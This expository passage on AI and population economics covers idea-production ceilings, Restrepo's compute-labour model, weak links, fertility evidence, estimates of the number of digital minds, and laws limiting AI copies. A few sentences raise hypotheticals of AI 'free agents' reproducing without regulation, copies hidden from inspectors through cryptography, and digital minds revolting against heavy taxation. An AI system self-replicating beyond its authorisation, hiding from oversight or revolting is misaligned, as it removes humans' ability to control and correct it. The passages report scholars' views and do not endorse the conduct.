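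A constant population still makes progress, only ever more slowly. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens when the population falls at a steady rate *h*. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is today's stock of ideas and *g* is now its growth rate today, the solution is

(A/A<sub>0</sub>)<sup>b</sup> = 1 + (b g/h)(1 − e<sup>−ht</sup>)

The last term disappears as time passes, so ideas approach a ceiling of

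A<sub>0</sub> × (1 + b g/h)<sup>1/b</sup>

If *b* is 3, a value from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and *g* and *h* are both 1 per cent, the ceiling on living standards is the cube root of 4, or 1.59 times today's level. Living standards rise to that ceiling and then stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

The ceiling exists because the total amount of future human effort is limited. A population that starts at 8 billion and shrinks by 1 per cent a year will live 800 billion person-years in all. A constant population of 8 billion would live that many in a century, so the shrinking population ends up with the ideas that the constant one would have found in that time.

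Half of the 59 per cent arrives within about 50 years. Jones gives longer half-lives, of 85 to 133 years, but for a population that falls by 0.5 per cent a year, where the ceiling is 91 per cent. At a 1 per cent decline, Jones's two sets of estimates of how hard ideas are to find put the ceiling between 60 and 90 per cent. Growth stops in all these cases, and also in an older model where ideas never get harder to find, which has a ceiling of 170 per cent.

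A shrinking population could get richer by inheriting more buildings and machines per person, but only if the population fell faster than the buildings and machines wore out. Jones notes that populations decline by perhaps 1 per cent a year at most, while capital loses 3 to 5 per cent or more. In the version of his model where families choose how many children to have, even a government that adopts the best possible population policy can fail to escape the trap if it waits too long.

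### Computers as researchers

Suppose computers can do everything a researcher does. Let *N* be the number of people, *C* the world's compute and *c* the compute needed to do one person's work. The number of searchers becomes

L = N + C/c

If compute grows at a steady rate *k*, the second term eventually dwarfs the first, however small it is today. Long-run growth in ideas is then *k*/*b*, which doesn't depend on *n*. The ceiling also disappears, because total research effort is no longer limited.

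The table gives an invented example. Computers start with 1 per cent of the world's research capacity, compute grows by 10 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. As before, *b* is 3 and ideas initially grow by 1 per cent a year.

| Years from now | People (start: 99) | Compute, in person-equivalents (start: 1) | Ideas if only people do research | Ideas with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
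| 50 | 60 | 148 | 1.29 times today's | 1.38 times today's |
| 100 | 36 | About 22,000 | 1.42 times today's | 4.1 times today's |

Computers overtake people after 42 years, but at 50 years the stock of ideas is only slightly larger than it would have been without computers. By year 100, the stock is growing by 3.2 per cent a year, close to its long-run rate of 3.3 per cent.

The example probably overstates what computers would add, since copies of one mind tend to think alike, as Hanson noted. Jones's full equation allows for duplicated effort by raising *L* to a power, which is 3/4 in one set of estimates. Ten times as many researchers then provide 5.6 times as much effective research effort. Copies of a single mind might duplicate more work than human researchers do, though developers could train different models or give copies different problems. The equation for *L* also assumes that computers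 can do a researcher's whole job. If people still have to do some essential part of it, adding compute helps much less.

### Restrepo's economy

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, has worked out the consequences for production as well as research. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, each with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy and machinery that computers control.

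Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is anything the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as energy production, logistics or farming. If the amount of bottleneck work stayed fixed, growth would stop or the price of that work would rise without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

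To see how the model works, suppose each unit of output takes one bookkeeping job and one repair job, so both are bottlenecks. There are 100 people, and each can do one job of either kind a day. A computer uses 1 unit of compute for a bookkeeping job and 4 for a repair job.

| Stage | Daily output | Daily pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| No computers: 50 people do each kind of job | 50 | 0.5 |
| Plentiful compute, but computers can only do bookkeeping | 100 | 1 |
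| 10,000 units of compute, and computers can do both | 2,080 | 0.8 |
| 20,000 units of compute, and computers can do both | 4,080 | 0.8 |

In the second stage, adding computers doesn't raise output, because 100 people can do only 100 repairs. If everyone stops working, output falls to zero. In the third stage, a unit of output takes 5 units of compute. The 100 people still do repairs, and each of them frees 4 units of compute for other jobs. This raises the effective supply of compute to 10,400 units, enough to make 2,080 units of output. If everyone stops working, output falls by less than 4 per cent, to 2,000.

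That is why output becomes additive in compute and labour. While some essential job needs a human, people and computers multiply each other's usefulness. Once computers can do all the essential jobs, a worker is worth a certain amount of extra compute and adds the same output however much compute there already is. Restrepo proves this for any production process in which doubling every input doubles output. Leaving out supplementary work that only humans do, the result is

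Y = v (C + c<sub>1</sub>H<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>H<sub>2</sub> + …)

where *v* is the output from one unit of compute, *H*<sub>1</sub> is the number of people with the first skill, *c*<sub>1</sub> is the compute it takes to replace one of them at the job where they save the most, and so on. In the example *v* is 0.2 and *c* is 4.

The cost of a replacement machine caps pay, as it did for the human lawyers, and employers will pay up to that cost, which is *v* × *c*, the value of the compute a worker saves. Musicians or waiters who keep their jobs because nobody bothers to automate them earn less than that, since higher pay would make automation worthwhile. Wages level off in this model, rather than falling to machine subsistence as they do in Hanson's, because compute and labour are the only scarce inputs and each extra unit of compute adds the same output.

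Comparative advantage does not preserve human specialities either. If only people did repairs, output could never rise above 100, so a growing economy has to use computers for repairs as well, even if people are relatively good at them.

### How small labour's share could become

Labour's share of income in this economy cannot exceed the human part of total computing capacity:

labour's share ≤ H c / (C + H c)

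Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At 10<sup>17</sup> each, the world's 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second. Their share is at most 50 per cent if computers have the same capacity, and at most 1 per cent if computers have 99 times as much, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>.

This is a long way off on Restrepo's own figures. He puts the world's compute at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, equal to 10,000 brains. It would have to double 26 times to reach the 1 per cent mark, or between 23 and 30 times for the lowest and highest brain estimates. But brains may be the wrong measure, because *c* is the amount of computation a computer needs to do the job. A pocket calculator does arithmetic with a minute fraction of the computation an accountant's brain uses, while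 a robot might need more computation than a plumber's brain to fix a pipe. If better software cut *c* to a tenth, the threshold would fall to a tenth as well.

Pay need not be low just because labour's share of income is tiny. In the example, labour's share drops from 3.8 to 2 per cent when compute doubles, but pay stays the same. Restrepo argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much as they did before there were computers, because otherwise they could set up a zone without AI and produce as before. He concedes that this fails if the zone has to compete with computers for land or energy, the scarce inputs behind Barnett's forecast of falling wages.

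Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published commentary on the model, doubt that workers are safe even without that problem. They argue that workers' pay should be compared with pay in today's economy, where computers already do some of the work. The example supports their doubt, because pay ends up higher than with no computers (0.8 against 0.5) but lower than when computers could do only bookkeeping. Repair workers earned a premium at that stage because nothing could replace them.

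How abruptly they lose it depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, computers take over jobs gradually and total wages rise along the way. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, pay can drop as soon as the software works. Thompson and colleagues expect a mix of the two. They also worry that people who own AI could gain enough political power to change how income is divided, which a model of competitive markets leaves out.

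### Growth without people, and without a singularity

Restrepo then adds research, using the same equation as Jones. Some compute goes into finding ideas and the rest into production. More compute now helps twice, since it does more work and also makes all work more productive. If compute grows at rate *k*, output grows at

g<sub>Y</sub> = k (1 + 1/b)

With *k* at 10 per cent and *b* at 3, output grows by 13.3 per cent a year. Population does not appear in the formula, so growth continues even if the number of people is falling. An economy that valued the future almost as much as the present would put about a quarter of its compute into research. Wages also rise in this version, because better technology makes each unit of compute, and so each worker, more productive. They grow at *k*/*b*, or 3.3 per cent a year, so they fall further behind output every year.

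Growth is fast here but never infinite, and Restrepo concludes that using AI for research does not necessarily cause an explosion. This conclusion depends on his assumption that compute grows at a constant rate whatever happens to the economy. Output is proportional to *C*<sup>1+1/b</sup>, so if a fixed share of it went into building computers at a constant price, the growth rate of compute would be proportional to *C*<sup>1/b</sup> and would rise as compute accumulated. In the model, compute would then become infinite at a finite date. Real factories would reach physical limits first, but the model gives no reason to expect growth to stay at 13.3 per cent.

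Thompson and colleagues make a related but opposite criticism. They suspect that compute will grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes, as hardware becomes harder to improve, and they ask for models that explain where compute comes from. If running an AI stays more expensive than hiring a person, firms may stop buying compute before they have automated everything. In one analysis they cite, human labour would remain cheaper for decades for many tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

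They also question whether doubling compute and labour would double output. Rare earth minerals and space could run short, and people might reach a point where they wanted little more of anything. On the other hand, they think Restrepo assumes more about AI than he needs to. Computers may never replace athletes, because people watch sport to see humans compete, but an economy can grow without more athletes. His argument only requires computers to do a set of jobs that is enough by itself to expand output without limit.

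### Weak links

Jones (2026) thinks AI could eventually cause very rapid growth, but that this will take much longer than many people in the industry expect. He points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. He calls such tasks weak links because output depends on the task that an economy does worst.

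The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share *s* of GDP become free and unlimited, while the amount of every other task stays the same. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily an economy can use more of one task to make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 as their main value and also show results for 0.5.

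| Tasks that become free and unlimited | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% |
| Half of all paid labour, a third of GDP | +19% | +50% |
| 90% of GDP | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% of GDP | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| Everything | No limit | No limit |

Unlimited software would thus make the economy about 2 per cent richer. But the example is a poor guide to the effect of copyable workers, who could do far more than write software. The second row is a closer match, though it understates the gain because it assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If half the workforce were freed from office work, many would look for jobs doing the tasks that computers still couldn't do, and output there would rise. The lower rows suggest that weak links matter most on the way to full automation, since even at 99 per cent the last few tasks limit output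 to a finite multiple.

There is decent evidence that weak links have mattered in the past. Computing has become much cheaper since 1985, yet information technology has remained between about 3 and 4.5 per cent of the US economy, according to figures Jones presented in February 2026. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. That figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated in each period. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated advantage over people in annual productivity growth shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

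Their forecasts vary even more with the assumptions. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the simulations set at 0.5 per cent a year.

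These simulations also assume a population that grows by 1 per cent a year, and this matters more than it may seem. In the intermediate case, where the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never gets there, long-run growth per person is

g = Φ n / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly automation and new ideas reinforce each other. For American business as a whole Φ is 0.95, and growth eventually reaches 19 per cent a year. But *n* is still in the formula. With a constant population the long-run rate is zero, as in the older theory, however many tasks computers have taken over. At the computer industry's pace Φ is about 2, the formula no longer applies, and growth explodes even if the population is constant. So an economy in which computers do nearly everything could still depend on population growth, if the feedback from automation to new ideas is weak enough.

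Restrepo's paper and Jones and Tonetti's disagree less than their titles suggest. Restrepo describes where an economy ends up once computers can do every essential task and there is enough compute to run them. Jones and Tonetti find the same outcome, or a more dramatic one, once the last weak link is automated, and their argument is mainly about how long that takes.

Critics of the weak-links forecasts mostly think that automation will come sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists and AI companies disagree mostly because economists take bottlenecks more seriously. A survey of forecasts by Karger, Kuusela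 and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, supports this explanation. It found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve.

### What happened where births fell

Birth rates have been falling for decades, so there is some evidence on how economies respond to a shortage of young workers. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020. In countries with one fewer birth per 100 inhabitants a year, GDP per working-age adult ended up about 26 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Total GDP was no lower, despite the smaller workforce.

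Scarce labour pushed firms to automate, according to the research summarised in NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026). Countries with lower birth rates later filed more patents for labour-saving technology, accumulated more capital and exported more high-tech goods. Countries that lost more people overall in the war of 1939–45 later had lower GDP per worker, but military deaths, which fell mostly on the young, predict higher GDP per worker. This suggests that a shortage of young workers, rather than a small population as such, encourages automation. Within the United States, areas with one birth fewer per 100 people in 1940 had wages about 16 per cent higher by 2020 than they would otherwise have had, according to the NBER summary.

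The economics blogger Noah Smith is not convinced. The 26 per cent shrinks to about 4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers control for education, urbanization and region together. The estimated effect on total GDP is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 25 per cent in either direction, so the data do not rule out a large loss. Smith also suspects that American wages rose in places like Boston and San Francisco because talented people and technology firms moved there, rather than because local families had been small in 1940.

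The past may also be a poor guide to much lower fertility. Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde's point that the population falls by 0.9 per cent a year at a fertility rate of 1.56, but by 3.35 per cent at 0.75. In Jones's formula, the faster decline lowers the ceiling on living standards from about 63 per cent above today's level to about 24 per cent above it.

A comparison between countries can't really test Jones's theory. South Korea, for example, can use ideas from everywhere, so its own birth rate hardly affects the stock of ideas available to it. The theory concerns the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas, which has not yet fallen. The study is fairly good evidence that firms automate when young workers are scarce, but it can't show that the world would keep making discoveries with far fewer people.

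Models that leave out such a response predict worse outcomes. In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026), replacing the UN's 2017 population projections with those of 2024 lowers projected world GDP in 2100 by 10 per cent, and using the UN's low-fertility projection lowers it by a third. The loss per person would be smaller, since there would also be fewer people.

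### More output, but not necessarily more minds

In these models compute replaces people as a source of work, but the number of minds is not a variable. The 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations per second that would reduce labour's share to 1 per cent could run 800 billion programs that each do as much computation as a human brain. They could also run a few enormous systems, or weather forecasts and factory controls that nobody would call minds. Restrepo's equation gives the same output in each case if the same work gets done. The *C*/*c* in the research equation is also a quantity of work, so a single program that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person can count as a thousand researchers.

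Output can grow for a long time while the human population shrinks, and an astronomer looking for signs of industry would see the growth. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent, then after a century the economy is 20 times as large, 37 per cent of the people are left, and output per person is about 55 times as high.

Greater wealth might also lead people to have more children. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, modeled how many children families choose to have and found that better AI raises fertility modestly by raising incomes. But this result holds only while AI makes human workers more valuable. If AI replaces workers easily enough, wages and fertility both fall in the model. Yango considers such easy replacement implausible on present evidence, but Restrepo assumes it will eventually happen.

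More computing power does not necessarily mean more copies of an agent. A company looking for a new drug may buy ten times as much computing power and use it to run ten times as many agents, or to run one program for longer, depending on which finds the drug more cheaply.

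## The case that human demand, ownership and law still set the limit

A drug company starts ten more agents only if it expects to profit from what they find. In the third view, decisions like this will keep determining the number of copies. Developers build AI systems for customers, people own the computers that run them, and governments can tax or forbid copying. Any one of these restraints might be enough to limit the number. For example, legislators could still stop the copying if customers always wanted more.

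### Minds made to order

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to work out how many digital minds people will want. The estimate sets aside the question of consciousness and looks for five visible traits:

- goals that stay the same over time and between situations
- a stable personality
- the ability to act in a complex environment, digital or physical
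- the ability to learn and change
- general intelligence

A system needs several of these traits to count, but not all. Shiller also grades systems by giving each trait 1, 2 or 3 points, squaring the total and dividing by 225, the square of the maximum 15 points. A virtual friend gets 14 points and scores 87 per cent, while a virtual employee gets 9 points and scores 36 per cent.

The demand-side method goes through more than a dozen uses, from robot pets to military drones. For each one, Shiller guesses when a good product will appear, how many customers it might have, how quickly they will adopt it, what share will ever buy it, how many each will own and what fraction of the products will have enough of the five traits. If a billion people might want some product, a fifth of them eventually buy two each, and half the products qualify, the result is 200 million digital minds. Every guess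 is a range, so a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the ranges. Adding up the uses gives these totals:

| | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Sum of high estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

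Shiller's summary mentions hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. The medians reach that level only around 2035, though the mean is already that high in 2030.

Only the means can properly be added together. Suppose that ten uses each have a 40 per cent chance of employing a billion minds, and otherwise employ none. The median for each use is zero, so the medians add up to zero. But if the uses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent, and the mean total is 4 billion. The first column's total is therefore probably too low for a middling outcome. The last column's total is too high, because it assumes that every use reaches its high estimate in the same year, when each has only a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding that estimate.

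On the supply side, Shiller projects the world's AI computing capacity in 2050 under five scenarios, which range from 10<sup>23</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations per second. Shiller then guesses what share of this capacity will run digital minds, most plausibly between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent, and divides the result by what one mind needs. That could be 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a program as demanding as a human brain, or 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> for a small language model. The middle scenario, with shares of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, has room for between 3 million and about 20 billion minds running at once.

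Shiller concludes that demand will probably run out before compute does. This looks right for companions. A virtual friend in the estimate is active for six hours a week, so the compute needed to run one can serve 28 in turn. Even if each friend needs as much compute as a human brain, 1.3 billion of them would use about 0.15 per cent of the world's capacity in the middle scenario. Restrepo's middle figure for the brain is a hundred times higher, which would raise their share to 15 per cent.

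The conclusion is less certain if the workers never rest. Running 12 billion minds day and night would use 37 per cent of capacity on Shiller's figure for the brain, and far more than 100 per cent on Restrepo's. If small language models were good enough for the work, running 12 billion of them would use only 0.05 per cent.

### Which uses follow the number of people

The number of people limits demand for AI companions. If 10 billion people spent all 16 of their waking hours talking to AI friends, one at a time, they could keep about 6.7 billion AI friends busy at any moment, and that number would shrink in proportion to the population. Demand for AI tutors depends on the number of pupils, and demand for robot nannies on the number of young children, so low fertility reduces both. A personal assistant can work while its owner sleeps, but it still handles only one person's affairs. Some people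 will also refuse such products or find them distasteful, and Shiller regards public comfort with person-like AI as one of the main unknowns.

Demand for office work and research isn't tied to human numbers in this way. A firm can use as many virtual employees as it has profitable work for, and a field such as biochemistry might use almost any amount of research. Demand is least tied to human numbers for simulations, where minds would live in artificial worlds for somebody's entertainment or study. A person who would never want a hundred friends might enjoy watching a simulated Rome with a million inhabitants.

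Shiller thinks that these uses may well never involve digital minds, but that the numbers could be enormous if they do. The median estimate for virtual employees in 2050 is zero, and the mean is 1.26 billion. Unlikely outcomes can dominate an average. In an invented example, a 10 per cent chance of 100 billion simulated people adds 10 billion to the expected total, while a 90 per cent chance of a billion virtual friends adds only 0.9 billion. Companions and assistants therefore make up most of the median total, while simulated people and office workers contribute most to the mean.

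Public discomfort limits the number of digital minds much more than the number of AI workers. The uses of AI with the most room to grow mostly involve software with a weak claim to being a mind. An employer may prefer software with no personality, partly because a person-like worker who cannot leave looks uncomfortably like a slave. If companies chose such software over virtual colleagues, the number of digital minds would stay low while the number of AI workers kept growing.

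The estimate also assumes that somebody orders every mind. Shiller considers "free agents", AI systems that people release to pursue goals of their own, and expects few of them because they would be risky and serve no clear purpose. Without regulation, however, some might reproduce and become very numerous. The model leaves out that possibility, so the finding that demand is the limit is partly an assumption.

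### A faster forecast

Other forecasters expect much faster growth. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The survey's definition of a digital mind is stricter than Shiller's. It requires the capacity for subjective experience and the ability to benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a human. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that such a mind would exist by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040 and 65 per cent by 2100.

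Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for digital minds to match the total welfare capacity of different numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A few respondents expected it to take centuries. Excluding answers of "never", the mean was 89 years for a billion humans and almost 500 for a trillion.

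A trillion is 11 times the highest total in Shiller's table. The unit could explain part of the gap, since one mind with very intense experiences might count as many humans, but most respondents doubted that such minds would contribute much in the first ten years. The assumption about 2040 probably matters more. If developers create a digital mind that early, it is presumably easy to do, and the hardware for many more will already exist. The sample also probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge.

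One argument in the survey was that a trillion minds, each using as much computation as a human brain, would need only 10<sup>27</sup> operations per second. That is about 30 times the world's computing capacity in Shiller's middle scenario for 2050. Only the most optimistic of the five scenarios reaches that level, although better software could make up some of the difference.

Respondents also listed reasons why growth might stop early. Few people might want such minds, each extra one might be less useful than the last, and governments might ban them or limit how fast companies could make them. People might also make them more slowly if they realized that their software could suffer.

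### Would owners ever have enough?

A trillion digital minds would be more than 100 for every living person. Someone would have to pay for their hardware, and today that is always a person or a human institution, such as a company or government. The number of copies then depends on how many these owners want.

People want only so much of any one thing, and nobody needs a thousand therapists. But the rich have always found new things to buy, and some of these could use a great deal of compute. Shiller imagines people using 10,000 times as much computing power as now for a more perfect picture, or having an assistant offer a second opinion on every choice they make. Habits like these would use data centre capacity without necessarily adding minds.

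Suppose nobody ever wants the work of more than 1,000 copies. Eight billion people would then want up to 8 trillion copies, far more than anyone forecasts for this century. After ten generations at 1.5 births per woman, there would be about 280 million people, who would want up to 280 billion copies. If wants level off like this, a modified form of the argument from affluence still holds. The number of copies can be huge, but it eventually falls along with the number of people. This requires the limit of 1,000 to hold even though each person would have inherited about 29 times as much property.

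Some wants have no obvious limit. A government that wants a stronger army than its neighbour's will order more drones whenever the neighbour does. Respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey also mentioned an ethical motive. Someone who thinks it is good to create happy lives has a reason to create as many as possible.

One such owner might be enough to overcome the limit. In a group of 1,000 people with equal computing power, suppose 999 spend everything they earn after repairs and one reinvests it. With a return of 5 per cent a year, the reinvestor will have as much computing power as all the others combined after 142 years. At 20 per cent, it takes 38 years.

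That arithmetic assumes the return never falls. If the reinvestor's agents make things for the other 999 owners, sales stop growing once those customers have enough. To keep expanding, the reinvestor must then have the agents build more chip factories and power stations for the reinvestor's own use. That takes land, ore and energy, which other people own, and owners who already have everything they want have little reason to sell. The reinvestor will also die, and the heirs may prefer to spend, though a company or foundation could keep reinvesting for much longer.

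Existing property rights might therefore slow such an owner on Earth, but nobody owns the asteroids. Bostrom and Shulman observe in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that the vast majority of the solar system's resources lie in space, and that a society with access to them could quickly dwarf one without. To reduce the risk of conflict over these resources, they recommend additions to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory in space. One determined owner is probably enough to overcome the limit in the long run, but only if that owner has access to resources that nobody else controls and governments do not intervene.

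### Taxes, permits, minimum wages and bans

Governments have several ways to intervene, and the earlier example of the contract lawyers shows how they differ. Without a limit, copying stopped at 100 million lawyers, who each earned the $15,000 a year that a copy cost. Suppose a government wants lawyers to earn $30,000. At that wage, clients will employ 25 million of them, the original million and 24 million copies.

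| Rule | Lawyers at work | Yearly pay | Yearly revenue | Yearly gain from one illegal copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 million | $15,000 | None | – |
| Tax of $15,000 a year on each copy | 25 million | $30,000 | $360 billion | $15,000 |
| Auction of 24 million yearly permits | 25 million | $30,000 | $360 billion | $15,000 |
| Minimum wage of $30,000 | 25 million | $30,000 | None | Up to $15,000 |
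| Ban on copies | 1 million | $150,000 | None | $135,000 |

Taxes and permits have the same effect until hardware gets cheaper. If the cost of a copy fell to $5,000 a year, the number of lawyers would rise to about 56 million under the tax but stay at 25 million under permits, while the price of a permit rose from $15,000 to $25,000. A government that wants a fixed ceiling has to issue permits or keep raising the tax.

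A minimum wage limits how many copies clients hire, but not how many exist. If the wage were twice the cost of a copy, it would be worth creating two copies for every job, even though only one would be hired. The law would also have to define an hour, because an emulation running at ten times human speed would experience ten hours in one. A minimum wage has no effect on present AI agents, since a company could pay its agent $30,000 and keep the money itself. If the government took the money instead, the rule would be a tax. Bostrom and Shulman nevertheless expect that laws on wages and workplace safety may have to apply inside computers if most citizens live and work there.

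The ban keeps human lawyers' pay highest, but it also makes cheating most profitable. The first person to run an illegal copy gains $135,000 a year, nine times as much as under the tax.

### Hidden copies, rival countries and delay

Hanson expected strong political pressure for a ban on emulations, since voters who object to competition from foreign workers would be unlikely to welcome "machine-people". But he argued that a ban would fail or backfire. Without a world government or strong agreements between countries, somebody would develop emulations elsewhere, so a ban would only delay them. Even a world government might not find copies hidden using cryptography.

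Hidden copies could also be the worst treated. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of a person, millions of copies might be tortured into working as slaves. A ban would leave such copies with no legal employer and good reason to fear the police.

He thought delay would make the eventual change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would keep improving during the ban. If hardware prices halved every two years, a copy's hardware would cost a thirty-second as much after ten years. Copies of the first people scanned after the ban could then multiply and gain experience before anyone else caught up, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. A sudden change would also make war and unrest more likely.

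Some of these objections are stronger than others. A hidden copy working as a lawyer needs one computer, but a hidden workforce of 100 million needs data centres and power stations, which inspectors can find. A ban could therefore prevent most of the fall in wages even if it failed to stop every copy. The objection about delay applies to a ban that a government later lifts all at once, but not to a permanent limit or a quota that rises each year. It also matters less for AI agents, because companies already run many copies of them, so a limit now would restrict an existing industry.

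Competition between countries is a harder objection to answer. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One limits copying and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years the second economy is 27 times as large as the first. People in the first country may be content with their way of life, but their country will have much less say in world affairs and may be unable to defend itself.

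Hanson preferred taxes to bans but had doubts about high taxes. If each copy counts as a person, a tax on copies would take money from poor copies and give it to relatively rich humans. Hanson also argued that groups who live and trade together rarely go to war, while segregated groups often do, so taxing copies heavily or treating them legally as property could make a revolt more likely. Caviola and Saad's respondents were divided on a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, with slightly more support than opposition.

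### Children, votes and benefits

Shulman and Bostrom think that people would accept restrictions on human reproduction, illiberal as they sound, if humans could multiply as easily as digital minds. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, some people would create far more children than they could support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Governments might require parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that similar rules for digital minds need not be unfair discrimination.

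A bond protects copies from destitution without limiting their number. In the lawyer example, a $150,000 bond at 10 per cent interest would cover a copy's costs of $15,000 a year indefinitely. But a copy that earns enough to support itself never draws on the bond, so its creator can collect the interest and, with enough capital, post another bond for the next copy. Bonds would make copying slower and harder for poor creators, but only permits would cap the number of copies.

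Copying also affects elections, since whoever could afford the most copies could outvote everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. Vote sharing doesn't cover new minds that a company or party designs to support its cause, because those minds have no original voter to share with. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that when anyone can mass-produce reliable supporters, a democracy must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. They also suggest giving illegal copies less political power than similar minds made legally, to reduce the incentive to make them.

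In the 2023 paper, the two philosophers also argue for regulation to protect the new minds. Human parents usually love their children, but a firm or state may have no such feelings about the minds it creates. The law should therefore prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. Consent is not always enough protection, because an unusually compliant mind could agree to anything and then multiply into a huge exploited underclass.

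Enforcing any of this would require governments to know what happens on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector with full access to a machine, which would report any crimes and keep no record of anything else. All parties could examine its source code beforehand. Most people would probably still object to a government program reading everything on their computers, and the inspector could only search computers that the authorities knew about.

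### A single coordinating authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that national rules might not be enough. If competition favours beings that give up leisure, art or even consciousness to multiply faster, any group that keeps them gradually loses ground. He concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy is a global policy that changes which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing some and subsidizing others.

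He called an authority that could do this a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code, if nearly everyone followed it and it provided for its own enforcement.

The argument is convincing if competitors are free to grow and those who hold back lose out. But limiting copies may not require the whole world to take part, at least for now, because few companies make the necessary hardware. Shiller estimates that Nvidia alone accounts for about 80 per cent of AI computing capacity. The governments that control the supply of advanced chips could roughly limit the number of copies everywhere, until other countries learned to make their own chips.

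Rival powers might also reach an agreement without a common government. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that two sides build together to enforce a deal and that neither can later change. If one side doubts it could spot hidden flaws, it can design the bot itself and let the more skilled side inspect it, provided it is able to build a capable enough bot. The two sides would still have to agree on how many copies to allow.

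### The comparison with slavery

Hanson has since objected to strict control on moral grounds. In *Don't enslave digital minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he starts from falling birth rates, which he expects to shrink the world's population within a few decades and pause innovation for a long time. A few centuries later, fertile and insular groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every 20 years, would replace today's dominant culture. Hanson blames the decline on "cultural drift", in which harmful habits can spread unchecked because societies now face so little competition.

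A competitive economy of digital minds could restore that competition. Hanson thinks humans have about 70 years' worth of innovation left before the pause and probably won't develop emulations or human-level AI in that time. That seems pessimistic given how much work AI agents already do. If such minds do arrive, he wants them to be as free to develop their own cultures as human children are when they grow up. Some people want to keep digital minds servile and tied to present human culture, which he says "looks a lot like slavery to me".

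The charge of slavery is about controlling what digital minds do and value. The post separately argues that limits on reproduction would weaken competition and so let cultural drift continue. A quota on new copies doesn't enslave anyone who already exists, though it does restrict an emulation that wants to copy itself, as a limit on births restricts human parents. If an AI agent has no wish to copy itself, a quota restricts only the company that runs it.

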